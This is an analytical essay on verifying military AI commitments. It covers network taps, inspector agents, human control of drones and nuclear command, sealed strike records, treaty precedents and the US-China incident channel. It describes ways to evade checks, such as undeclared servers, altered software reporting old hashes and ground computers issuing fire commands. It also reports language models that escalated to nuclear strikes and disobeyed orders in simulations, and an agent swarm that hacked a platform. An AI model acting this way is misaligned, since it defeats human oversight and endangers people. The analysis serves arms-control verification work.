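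A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's. If it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100, one false alarm a day would remain to be investigated. Exact re-running could remove nearly all the alarms that come from rounding. But software that judges the purpose of an exchange will make a different kind of mistake, which a second program trained on similar examples may well repeat.

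Investigating an alarm also undoes some of the secrecy that made the system acceptable. To find out whether an exchange broke the rules, somebody may have to read it, and it would usually turn out to be a legitimate military secret. Cankaya proposes that the two states agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not specify the steps in the draft.

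Two readers of the draft saw false alarms as a serious problem for the plan. Cankaya relies on deterrence, since the verifier has to catch a state cheating in secret only once. The readers replied that being caught once means little if the verifier has learned to treat alarms as malfunctions. One of them said the least specified part of the plan was how to tell a breach from an error. Capturing the traffic looked like an engineering problem to this reader, who could not see what anyone would build to tell breaches from errors. There is also the opposite danger, that a government will treat every alarm as a violation and soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya had raised this danger too, using the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example.

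### An approved model put to a prohibited use

Cankaya thinks the hardest breach to detect is a host running an approved model for a prohibited purpose. Changing what the officer in the example does shows why.

If the officer uses a model that is not on the list, the verifier's new answer won't match the recorded one. If the data center secretly trains a model, the declared inference cannot account for all of its traffic and computing time. In both cases something in the log is false, and a computer can find the contradiction without interpreting the text.

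But suppose the officer gives the approved model 10,000 lines of code from a power station's control system and asks it to find the flaws. The weights match the hash, a second run produces the same answer, and the log is correct. Whether the officer has broken the ban depends on whose power station it is and what the officer wants to do with the flaws. The code might reveal whose station it is, but the officer's purpose may not be written down anywhere.

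Checking the list of uses takes judgment, unlike checking the list of models, which only requires comparing two numbers. Cankaya would leave this judgment to "inspector agents", AI models that read the exchange inside the sealed facility and report a verdict. The existing examples are modest. One demonstration used Claude to tell training from inference and to estimate a model's size from readings such as power and temperature, which is much easier than determining purpose. In another proposal, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Cankaya lists the accuracy of such auditors and their resistance to deliberate deception as open questions.

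The host has to keep the old text for as long as the agreement requires, so the verifier could screen it again years later with better software. Someone planning a breach today would have to guess what that software will recognize. The prospect of later detection could deter a government that expects to be held to account, but the detection itself would come too late to protect the power station.

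Cankaya reasons that a system able to detect this breach could also detect the easier ones. The reverse does not hold, because a host could pass every test of its models, hardware and computing time for a year and the verifier would still know very little about what the host's officers were trying to do.

### Use on undeclared hardware

All the sampling figures assume that the prohibited exchanges pass through a tap. If 90% of the 5,000 take place on computers that the host never declared, only 500 can be sampled, and the chance of drawing at least one falls from 99.3% to 39%. If 99% take place there, the chance falls to 4.9%, and if all of them do, it is zero at any sampling rate.

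Cankaya's design does not cover undeclared data centers. When a reader pointed out that the plan would not work without reliable chip tracking, Cankaya agreed and called the solutions more political than technical. Lucid also excludes undeclared computers from what it can verify.

Strict checks could even make the problem worse. Another reader of Cankaya's draft argued that if monitored computers become slow and awkward to use, operators will move their serious work elsewhere, including work that breaks no rules. Undeclared computers would then no longer be suspicious in themselves. Limiting how much the checks disrupt work therefore helps the verifier as well as the host.

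Baker and colleagues do include hidden data centers among the things to verify. They propose six layers of evidence, largely independent of one another:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors such as power meters, combined with the re-running of declared work
4. programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. intelligence agencies

They believe that any one of these, fully developed, could verify an agreement. They expect that a determined state could get around the first three for now, and those three still need a good deal of research. The other three depend on people, could start much sooner, and can cover what the equipment misses. For example, an engineer may know that an undeclared server exists, and the officer who asked for the flaws knows what they were wanted for.

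Baker and colleagues, however, limit their claims to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Whistleblowers and interviews work better when more people know the secret and when those people are less loyal. A program that reads a billion people's messages needs a large staff, any of whom might talk. But a search for flaws in a power grid can run on one server, and perhaps only half a dozen people would know about it.

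## Checking human control of weapons and military command

Even a complete record of a model's computations would not show whether a human made the decision that followed. To check a promise of human control, like those made at Lima and Shenzhen, an observer needs evidence for three claims.

| Claim | Record it would leave | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human can intervene | Designs, code and test results | Whether anyone ever does |
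| A human did approve | A command, with its time and the identity of the person who gave it | Whether that person judged anything |
| The approval was more than a formality | What the screen showed, how long the officer had, how often officers refuse | What the officer was thinking |

Official rules tend to focus on the first claim, which engineers can test before any war. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the US directive on autonomous weapons as it then stood. The directive required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon also had to complete its attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A weapon could meet both requirements even if no officer had looked at the particular target.

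It is also unclear what counts as approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, noted that the directive relied on a human operator "selecting" the target but did not explain what selecting involved. If the software finds only one possible target, the operator might just say "Go". Gubrud and Altmann wanted a much stricter rule, under which commanders would have to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. An officer who approves a target after reading only an AI summary of the evidence would break this rule, so it would probably prohibit much of how armies now use AI.

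Records of time and staffing can help check the third claim. If one officer had approved all 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war in Iran, that officer would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers on duty at all times could have spent about 14 minutes on each. A very short time per target rules out careful review, but a longer time doesn't prove that careful review happened, because the officer may have spent it on something else.

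How often officers refuse is also informative. Suppose that 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong and that careful officers notice half of the errors, so they refuse 2.5% of all recommendations. The chance that they would refuse none is

- in 100 recommendations: 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8%
- in 1,000 recommendations: 0.975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 100 billion

A long log with no refusals would therefore be strong evidence that the officers were approving everything. But the observer would have to know how often the software is wrong, and a state that expected this test could tell its officers to refuse a few targets at random.

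### Remote control and autonomy look the same from outside

The state that fired the weapon holds all of these records. A rival without access to them has to judge from the weapon itself, and a drone under remote control can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets. A weapon with neither a cockpit nor a communications link presumably acts alone. But as *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) points out, having a cockpit or a link doesn't show that a weapon cannot act alone.

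Gubrud and Altmann thought a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, since inspectors could see whether a vehicle had room for a crew. A ban that permits remote control is much harder to verify. A drone may already find, track and rank targets by itself, then wait for a human signal before attacking. Changing a software setting could be enough to remove that wait.

Radio traffic does not show whether a person is controlling a drone, because an encrypted link may carry an officer's commands or only video from the drone. Jamming the link is a better test. If the drone still attacks, it may be choosing targets itself, but an operator could also have picked the target before losing contact. Some drones are steered through an optical fiber, which jamming does not affect.

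The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the two missiles looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads, which inspectors could tell apart by measuring neutrons. Neutron measurements cannot distinguish two drones that differ by one software setting. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test, because experts do not yet agree on any way to infer a model's likely behavior from its internal workings.

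### Inspecting only the part that fires

Inspectors could look for the setting in the software, but no military is likely to let a rival read all of a drone's code. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes that they read only a small part of it. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, targeting and firing, and many of them run their own software. The inspection would work like this:

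1. The states agree on what AI must not control, for example the release of weapons.
2. The drone's designers separate the subsystem that releases weapons from the others and open it to inspectors. Mittelsteadt calls this a verification zone.
3. The other subsystems stay closed, as quarantine zones. Inspectors assume that AI controls all of them.
4. Every command to the weapons passes through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts or blocks commands according to their source and type.
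5. Inspectors read the checkpoint's code and trace each permitted command back to its source. If the command to fire can come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails.

The main advantage of checking a list of permitted commands is that an inspector can do it without understanding the AI. Even a large model's developers may be unable to explain how it reaches an answer.

Mittelsteadt would also allow mixed checkpoints, which would let navigation software in a quarantine zone send target coordinates to the weapons but block it from sending the command to fire. This would make the scheme easier for armies to accept. But a drone would still pass inspection if AI picked the coordinates and an operator pressed the button each time. The inspection supports the claim that a human has to act, but it doesn't show that the human exercises any judgment.

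A remotely controlled drone receives the command to fire by radio, and a computer on the ground could send that command instead of a person. Harack and colleagues describe this as a way around any limit on what the drone can do alone. Inspectors would have to extend the verification zone to the ground station and trace the command to a physical control. Cheating this way leaves the drone vulnerable to jamming, because it must stay in contact with the ground.

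The scheme would not fit many existing weapons, because their subsystems are too closely connected to separate. Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce it gradually as they design new weapons, so older drones could remain outside the checks for years.

### When the software changes after the inspection

A drone can receive new software the day after it passes inspection. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. It affects verification zones because the checkpoint is itself a program, and changing a few lines could let the AI fire. Physical separation is less vulnerable. If no wire or radio link connects the AI to the weapons, someone has to open the drone and install one, which a later inspection might discover.

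Inspectors could instead check the drone's hardware, which a software update can't change. The owner might prove that its processor, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy. But recognizing a target takes little computation. A small image-recognition model needs roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP per image, so examining ten images a second takes 10¹¹ FLOP per second, around 1% of what the AI processor in a recent phone can do. Few armies would accept a drone with less computing power than that, since navigation and resistance to jamming also need it. Some weapons, such as land mines, need no computer to act without a human. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt mines by classing them as automatic rather than autonomous.

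Mittelsteadt suggests a similar check, in which inspectors look for specialized AI chips. He calls this method blunt because ordinary processors can run the AI on a small drone, so he recommends it as a first pass.

Inspectors could instead approve a particular model and then confirm that it is still installed. They would test the model, record its hash, and later compare that with a hash of the software in the drone. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on board that periodically computes the hash and broadcasts it, so that inspectors would not have to return.

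Armies have good reasons to update their weapons often, and any change to the software changes the hash, whether it is a harmless correction or a new way of firing. If a state had ten types of drone and updated each one every two weeks, inspectors would have 260 versions a year to approve. If each approval took a week, the drones would always be running software at least a week out of date, which could leave them vulnerable if the enemy had just found a new way to jam them. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which hardware permanently ties one model to one device. Inspectors would then have no updates to approve, but the state could not update its weapons at all, which they consider a major obstacle.

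Altered software could also report the old hash, so both sides would have to trust the hardware that computes it. In the least speculative design that Harack and colleagues found, the drone encrypts its model with its own key and can still prove which model it holds. In principle, a state that recovered the wreckage could check whether the drone had carried the approved model. As far as Harack and colleagues knew, nobody had built the hardware. They guessed that it might take several years of focused effort, and were unsure that it would work.

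Mittelsteadt also proposes monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that a drone's computer emits as it runs. A sensor could learn the pattern produced by the approved software and report anything unfamiliar. Research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a nearly identical method to detect malware and succeeded more than 99% of the time. But aging circuits change the radiation, and power lines and radar jammers may too. If jammers set off false alarms, the sensor would be of little use in a war.

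### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid much of the update problem by checking each attack instead of the weapon. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, so they wanted states to be able to prove afterward that a human had directed a particular attack.

Suppose an officer uses a drone to attack a truck. The drone works only with two physical keys, one that identifies the officer and one that identifies the responsible commander. The console records what the officer sees and every command the officer gives, while a camera films the officer's hands and the screen. The officer selects the truck and then confirms the attack as a separate action.

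The state keeps the last stretch of this data, up to and including the command to attack, as the record of the engagement. A device called a glass box, whose design is open to both sides, computes a hash of the record and adds the time. This is a cryptographic commitment: if the state later changed the record, it would no longer match the hash. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the weapon fired. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit periodically to copy the hashes and check that the boxes still work.

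A month later, a rival claims that the drone chose the truck by itself. The treaty organization asks for the record and checks whether it matches the hash, whether the command came before the shot, and whether the drone's box received the same code from the console. If the drone fired and its box holds no code, the state has to explain why.

The records of attacks need not take up much space. Thirty seconds of video and other data for each attack, at 20 megabits per second, would come to 75 megabytes, so the records of 1,000 attacks would fit on a memory card. But a drone that recorded continuously at the same rate for 90 days would collect about 19 terabytes. Harack and colleagues doubt that weapons could store full logs on board during deployments of months or years.

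Sealed records are good evidence that a human gave the command. They can also give some evidence of the quality of the decision, since they show what was on the screen and for how long. But the hash protects only against later changes to the record, so an officer who approved every request without considering it would still produce a record that passes the hash check.

New software cannot remove the need for a valid record, but it could interfere with the drone's glass box. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the box could detect a shot without a signal from the weapon. The scheme does not cover a drone that the state never registered, and a weapon that has not yet fired has no record to examine. A state could therefore prepare an autonomous option in secret and switch it on in the first hours of a war, when it would worry least about a later inquiry.

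Gubrud and Altmann replied that a militarily useful system would need large tests, which are hard to hide. This is reasonable, but their own proposal weakens the argument somewhat because it would allow autonomous defenses against incoming missiles and shells. A state could present some tests of a prohibited weapon as tests of these permitted defenses.

Gubrud argued in 2014 that the prospect of an inquiry should be enough to deter states. Whether it would deter them depends on whether they would open their records to the inquiry. A hash would have prevented anyone from rewriting the record of the strike on the school in Minab, but it could not have made the Pentagon release its findings or show the record to Iran.

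### What inspections would reveal

States refuse inspections to protect military secrets, even when they have no cheating to hide. Harack and colleagues explain that this trade-off between transparency and security depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond compliance, and how much the rival already knows from its own intelligence. The neutron detector worked well because it checked only one narrow fact. Inspecting an AI weapon reveals more, and an adversary could use almost any detail of the design to develop countermeasures.

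Each of the proposed checks risks, to some degree, revealing information an adversary could use. An inspector who traces how commands reach a drone's weapons also learns where a hacker might insert false ones, and Mittelsteadt accepts that his scheme would increase cyber risk. An enemy who sees proof that a drone's processor is weak learns what the drone can't do. Checking the installed model could expose it to theft unless the hardware keeps it encrypted.

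Records reveal the least while they stay sealed, though the number of hashes could show how many attacks a state has carried out. To hide that number, Harack and colleagues suggest combining the hashes from many weapons into one code, sent daily or weekly. Opening a record shows what the sensors can see and how the officers work. The states could agree to open records only years after the war. This would protect most of the secrets and might still discourage some violations, but a rival couldn't use the records to check for violations during the war.

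Refusing inspection is therefore poor evidence of a violation. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. Foreign powers could have used that information to attack the regime.

The trade-off also helps explain why Harack and colleagues expected limits on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort. No binding international rule of this kind exists yet. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a week of negotiations in Geneva ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The talks work by consensus, so any government can block a result, and activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language.

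A year earlier, Russia and the United States had also opposed a milder step, a UN resolution on military AI that set up informal exchanges between governments. It received 167 votes in favor and five against. For now, governments mostly write their own procedures for human control and judge their own compliance.

### Nuclear command

More governments have agreed in principle to human control of nuclear weapons than of other weapons, but their promises cover different parts of the launch process. Before a launch, sensors detect a possible attack, software and officers assess it, advisers present options, a leader decides, and staff authenticate the order and send it to the crews. A ban on AI in the launch decision covers only one of these steps.

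*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces how the wording has changed. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but had dropped it by November, after talks with allies suggested that the subject needed much more discussion. The language returned in 2024 in a nonbinding document from an international summit on military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the document, but China, which attended the summit, did not. Two months later in Lima, Xi agreed to the narrower promise, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it.

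The broadest rule on human control is in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025, which demanded "human control and oversight" of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives the earlier committee vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear weapon state abstained or voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States voted no. The governments whose conduct matters most have therefore not accepted the rule.

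One reason may be that computers already do part of this work. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are semi-automated. AI could improve how these systems process, check and present information. If it reduced false alarms, banning it would make an accidental war more likely. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

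A state can keep a promise that a human will make the decision even if an AI assessment leaves that person little to decide. A leader facing a missile attack has little time, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive and much of that passes before the leader hears of it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more. If software had already combined all the evidence into one confident assessment, an officer in his place would have found it harder to disagree, but the decision would still have counted as human.

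AI advice creates a similar problem. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In a later test of 12 models, some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These models are now old, and a simulation differs from real military command. Still, if a model with such a tendency drew up a leader's options, the leader might choose freely among options that were each too aggressive.

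Records might not reveal a system's internal reasoning. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a hypothetical system that correctly logs every authentication and every message from an ally, while its internal reasoning discounts what the ally said and moves toward a first strike. An inspector reading the logs would see that staff had followed the procedure.

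Nuclear command is also becoming harder to separate from conventional command. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces in one network uses AI to analyze incoming data, and that linking nuclear command to the network is a priority. The same software could then inform decisions about both conventional and nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was being integrated without adequate safeguards, and urged every nuclear-armed state to review its systems. Such reviews could prevent accidents, but they would give a rival evidence only if the government shared the results.

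The checks for drones work poorly for nuclear command. Verification zones would suit the equipment that transmits launch orders, since it has a narrow function and AI has no need to control it. But a rival that found a flaw in that equipment might be able to block retaliation, so states would guard it more closely than almost anything else. Sealed records are useful only if there are attacks to record. An army may carry out thousands of drone strikes in a war, and an observer can look for patterns in them. With nuclear weapons, a violation might not appear in the records until a nuclear war had begun.

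Leaders have a strong reason of their own to keep the decision to launch, because a machine that can launch without them also takes away their power. States have sometimes helped rivals keep control of their weapons. The United States, for example, gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without a code. According to Harack and colleagues, when the United States considered giving Pakistan similar help, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let the Americans block its weapons, and nobody could prove that it would not.

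## Rewriting a use commitment so that a breach can be seen

Negotiators can make a promise about conduct easier to check by replacing it with promises about objects and events. An inspector can look for a cable, a record or an aircraft, but not for "involvement". The new promises never cover exactly the same conduct as the original, so negotiators have to decide which parts of the original they can give up.

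### What the Shenzhen wording leaves open

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three different ways, which AsiaOne quoted. Imagine a war in which a president orders an air campaign. From then on, software picks 1,000 targets a day and sends drones to attack them, and no officer looks at any of the targets. Whether this breaks the understanding depends on which of Bessent's sentences applies:

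- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved": no breach, because the president launched the campaign.
- AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions": a breach if a day of attacks counts as one action, but perhaps not if each attack counts separately.
- Humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes: a breach, unless the president's order counts as involvement in everything that followed.

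"Involved" could mean that a person approved each target, approved the general plan, could stop the attack, or merely received a report afterward. "Major" could refer to the number of targets, the type of weapon or the consequences. Firing one missile is a small operation, but it may start a war if it kills a head of state. "Autonomous" could cover the guns that warships already carry to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a human command, which presumably neither government intends to give up.

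Even the name of the technology is uncertain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China still calls it AI in its statements. If a small image-recognition program chose the wrong target, its owner could argue that the program was not a super intelligence and so was not covered by the commitment.

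Better surveillance would not solve these problems of definition. An observer who knew every detail of the imaginary campaign still couldn't tell whether it broke the understanding.

### Four claims that an observer could check

On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how goals for governing AI can become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They note that the methods differ in maturity and that governments and companies would have to help find arrangements that both countries accept.

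For training, the rewriting is fairly simple. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, which no inspector can measure. Their proposed agreement would restrict the scale of AI training, which inspectors can measure in FLOP. Human involvement has no such unit, so a use commitment needs more rewriting. The Shenzhen understanding could become four claims, with illustrative numbers:

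| Claim | What would count as a breach | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| No computer that runs AI has a data connection to the equipment that sends launch orders to nuclear missiles | One such connection | Inspectors on site; staff who report it |
| A named officer orders every missile or drone strike on another country, and the attacker deposits a sealed record of the order within 24 hours | A strike without a record, or a record without an order | The country under attack, together with whoever holds the records |
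| Neither state has armed uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of more than 15 meters | One such aircraft | Satellite analysts, for the size; inspectors, for the weapons |
| Each state tells the other within 24 hours if a weapon fires without an officer's command | An incident that the state did not report | Victims, bystanders, intelligence agencies, staff |

None of these claims uses the words "involved", "major" or "autonomous". The rule on strikes replaces "major" with "on another country", which the victim can usually establish. If the victim counts 40 strikes and the attacker has deposited records of only 37, the attacker has to explain the other three, perhaps by showing that someone else carried them out.

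The rule on aircraft would also ban large drones under full remote control, which the Shenzhen understanding allows. The rule is deliberately broader because outsiders can measure a drone's wingspan in a satellite image but cannot tell whether it is remotely controlled or autonomous.

### The test ban of 1963

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could check most of it from outside. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust, which other countries can collect once the wind carries it across the border. An underground explosion might leave only a tremor, which instruments could not always distinguish from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year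 and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's language.

Neither three nor seven visits a year would have given certainty. Suppose seismologists recorded 70 doubtful tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random where to go. Three visits would have had about a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits about 42%. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. This invented example illustrates Daley's point that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept.

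The negotiators failed to agree on a full ban. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It did not need inspectors. Radioactive fallout declined, although France and China did not sign and both later tested bombs in the atmosphere. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, because the two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more than a thousand there over the following decades.

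Negotiators could divide a use commitment in the same way. They could cover the uses that outsiders can observe, such as strikes on other countries, and leave out AI advice to commanders, which only someone with access to the command network could check. That would be easier to agree on, but the omitted uses would then be clearly legal, and armies would have strong reason to expand them.

Daley also describes how opponents of a ban used technical doubts. A state could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, but how much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed that cheating would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and the consequences of getting caught. In a debate about AI, opponents could make similar use of the possibility of undeclared servers,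 since there will always be places inspectors have not visited.

Joint experiments can narrow such disputes. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks a similar group for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles.

### The INF Treaty of 1987

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, rather than capping their number or regulating their use. So once the two sides had destroyed their stocks, a single confirmed missile of this kind was a breach.

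A total ban is much easier to check than a limit. Suppose that the Soviet Union had secretly kept 50 missiles, and that American intelligence had a 2% chance per year of identifying each one. The chance of finding at least one within a year would have been

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose the treaty had allowed 400 missiles and the Soviet Union had 450. American analysts would have needed to identify 401 of them to prove a violation. A total ban also leaves no legitimate reason to train crews or make spare parts for the banned missile, so evidence of either is suspicious in itself.

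The treaty still had to deal with the permitted SS-25, which looked like the banned SS-20. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The method relied on missiles being too big to leave a factory unnoticed. It could work for large drones too, but a model's weights can leave a laboratory through a cable. The nearest equivalent to the factory gate is a network tap at the edge of a data center, but recognizing what passes through it is much harder.

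The INF Treaty also protected outside monitoring. In a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and seven that forbade concealment. All came from treaties between two parties, so they would suit an agreement between the United States and China. Such a clause would be easy to add. An agreement that limited drones by size, for example, could also forbid building roofs over their parking areas. A new roof would then be a breach even if nobody learned what was under it.

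A ban on a whole class can still lead to disputes about measurement. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, the 9M729. Russia acknowledged the missile but insisted that its range was less than 500 kilometers. Wingspan is easier to measure than range, which is a reason to prefer limits on wingspan.

### Comparing five substitutes

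The four claims use four kinds of substitute. A further option is to allow only named models at listed sites.

| Substitute | What becomes visible | Main cost | What the original promise loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of AI from launch systems | A forbidden connection, to inspectors on site | Inspectors learn the layout of very sensitive equipment | AI can still shape warnings and advice |
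| Named models at listed sites | An unlisted model or site | The rival gets a list of command centers, and updates take longer | Any control over what people use the models for |
| Records for later inspection | The order behind each attack, afterward | Opening a record reveals sensors and procedures | Little in principle, but the evidence arrives late |
| Reports of incidents | Failures that the responsible state admits | Embarrassment, and clues to weak points | Any limit on conduct that the state is willing to report |
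| A ban on a class of systems | The object itself, sometimes from space | The state gives up useful and harmless systems as well | Smaller weapons and software remain legal |

The substitutes closest to the original promise tend to depend most on the cooperation of the state being checked. Sealed records come closest to showing whether a human made each decision, but the state can refuse to open them. A ban on large drones has much less to do with human decisions, but an analyst with commercial satellite images could find evidence of a violation without anyone's permission.

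If a commitment listed the approved models and sites, an observer could prove a breach by showing that an unlisted model or site was in use. Suppose each state lists 20 command centers where AI may help choose targets, along with hashes of the approved models. If a defector reveals that a 21st center uses AI this way, that use is a breach, and nobody has to find out what the center's officers asked the model. The INF Treaty had a similar rule while the two sides were destroying their missiles, under which any missile that was neither at a listed site nor in transit was a violation. But a missile base is much harder to hide than a server, so a list of AI sites would deter less. Governments would also hesitate to give a rival 20 locations that it could attack in a war.

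Daley describes a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that can help negotiators choose. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish a weapon from permitted technology, and how deeply that technology is integrated into civilian industry. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international inspections.

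By this standard, nuclear launch equipment is a promising place to start, because it has no civilian use and does not need AI. A rule keeping AI physically separate from this equipment would also build on the Lima statement, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends using as the basis for official talks on military AI. The main difficulty is that inspectors would need access to highly secret equipment. A server that runs a language model has civilian uses, like the fermenter, so rules about models and sites would leave inspectors with far more ambiguous cases.

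Cost also matters, though probably less than secrecy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at existing treaty organizations earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A team of thirty, as at Votkinsk, would cost $2.4 million to $3.9 million a year at inspectors' pay and $15 million to $90 million at engineers' pay. Two large governments could afford that for a few dozen sites, but would still have trouble persuading engineers to leave their companies.

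### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have come closest to adopting incident reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that in May 2026 Beijing announced talks on AI as a formal result of Trump's summit with Xi there, while Washington issued no parallel statement. On September 20, after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Six days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed an agreement on a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

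*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "SI" for the technology and the Chinese text uses "AI". The channel is much better documented than the Shenzhen understanding because each government has published its own version of the promise.

The US and China promised to establish a channel, but neither published sentence requires them to use it. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

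The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but there seems to be no public report of it. According to Xinhua, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what China calls a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could include definitions for the channel or for human involvement in military decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump used the Shenzhen talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation, so he may resist any obligation on American companies.

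To turn the channel into a checkable promise, the US and Chinese governments would have to define which incidents they must report, to whom and by when. Lim and Kok (2026) interviewed Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun suggested designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He argued that such a system requires only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

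Earlier US-China channels have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two governments could agree to a weekly test call, since both would notice at once if nobody answered. The think tank IAPS would add consultation and a review after each incident. Its *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that industry representatives take part alongside technical officials and cybersecurity experts.

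Company involvement matters because many incidents will begin with companies. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington could report it in time only if the company told Washington promptly. Lim and Kok note that the proposed alert system does not involve the private sector.

A duty to report is also only as strong as the chance that someone else will discover what a state leaves out. Suppose a rival discovers one in five serious incidents on its own. A state that hides one incident has an 80% chance of keeping it secret, while a state that hides ten has only an 11% chance of keeping them all secret. The duty therefore works much better against habitual concealment than against a single cover-up. It also works better if reporting an incident doesn't lead to punishment, because otherwise silence may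 be the safer choice.

### Keeping the substitute and breaking the purpose

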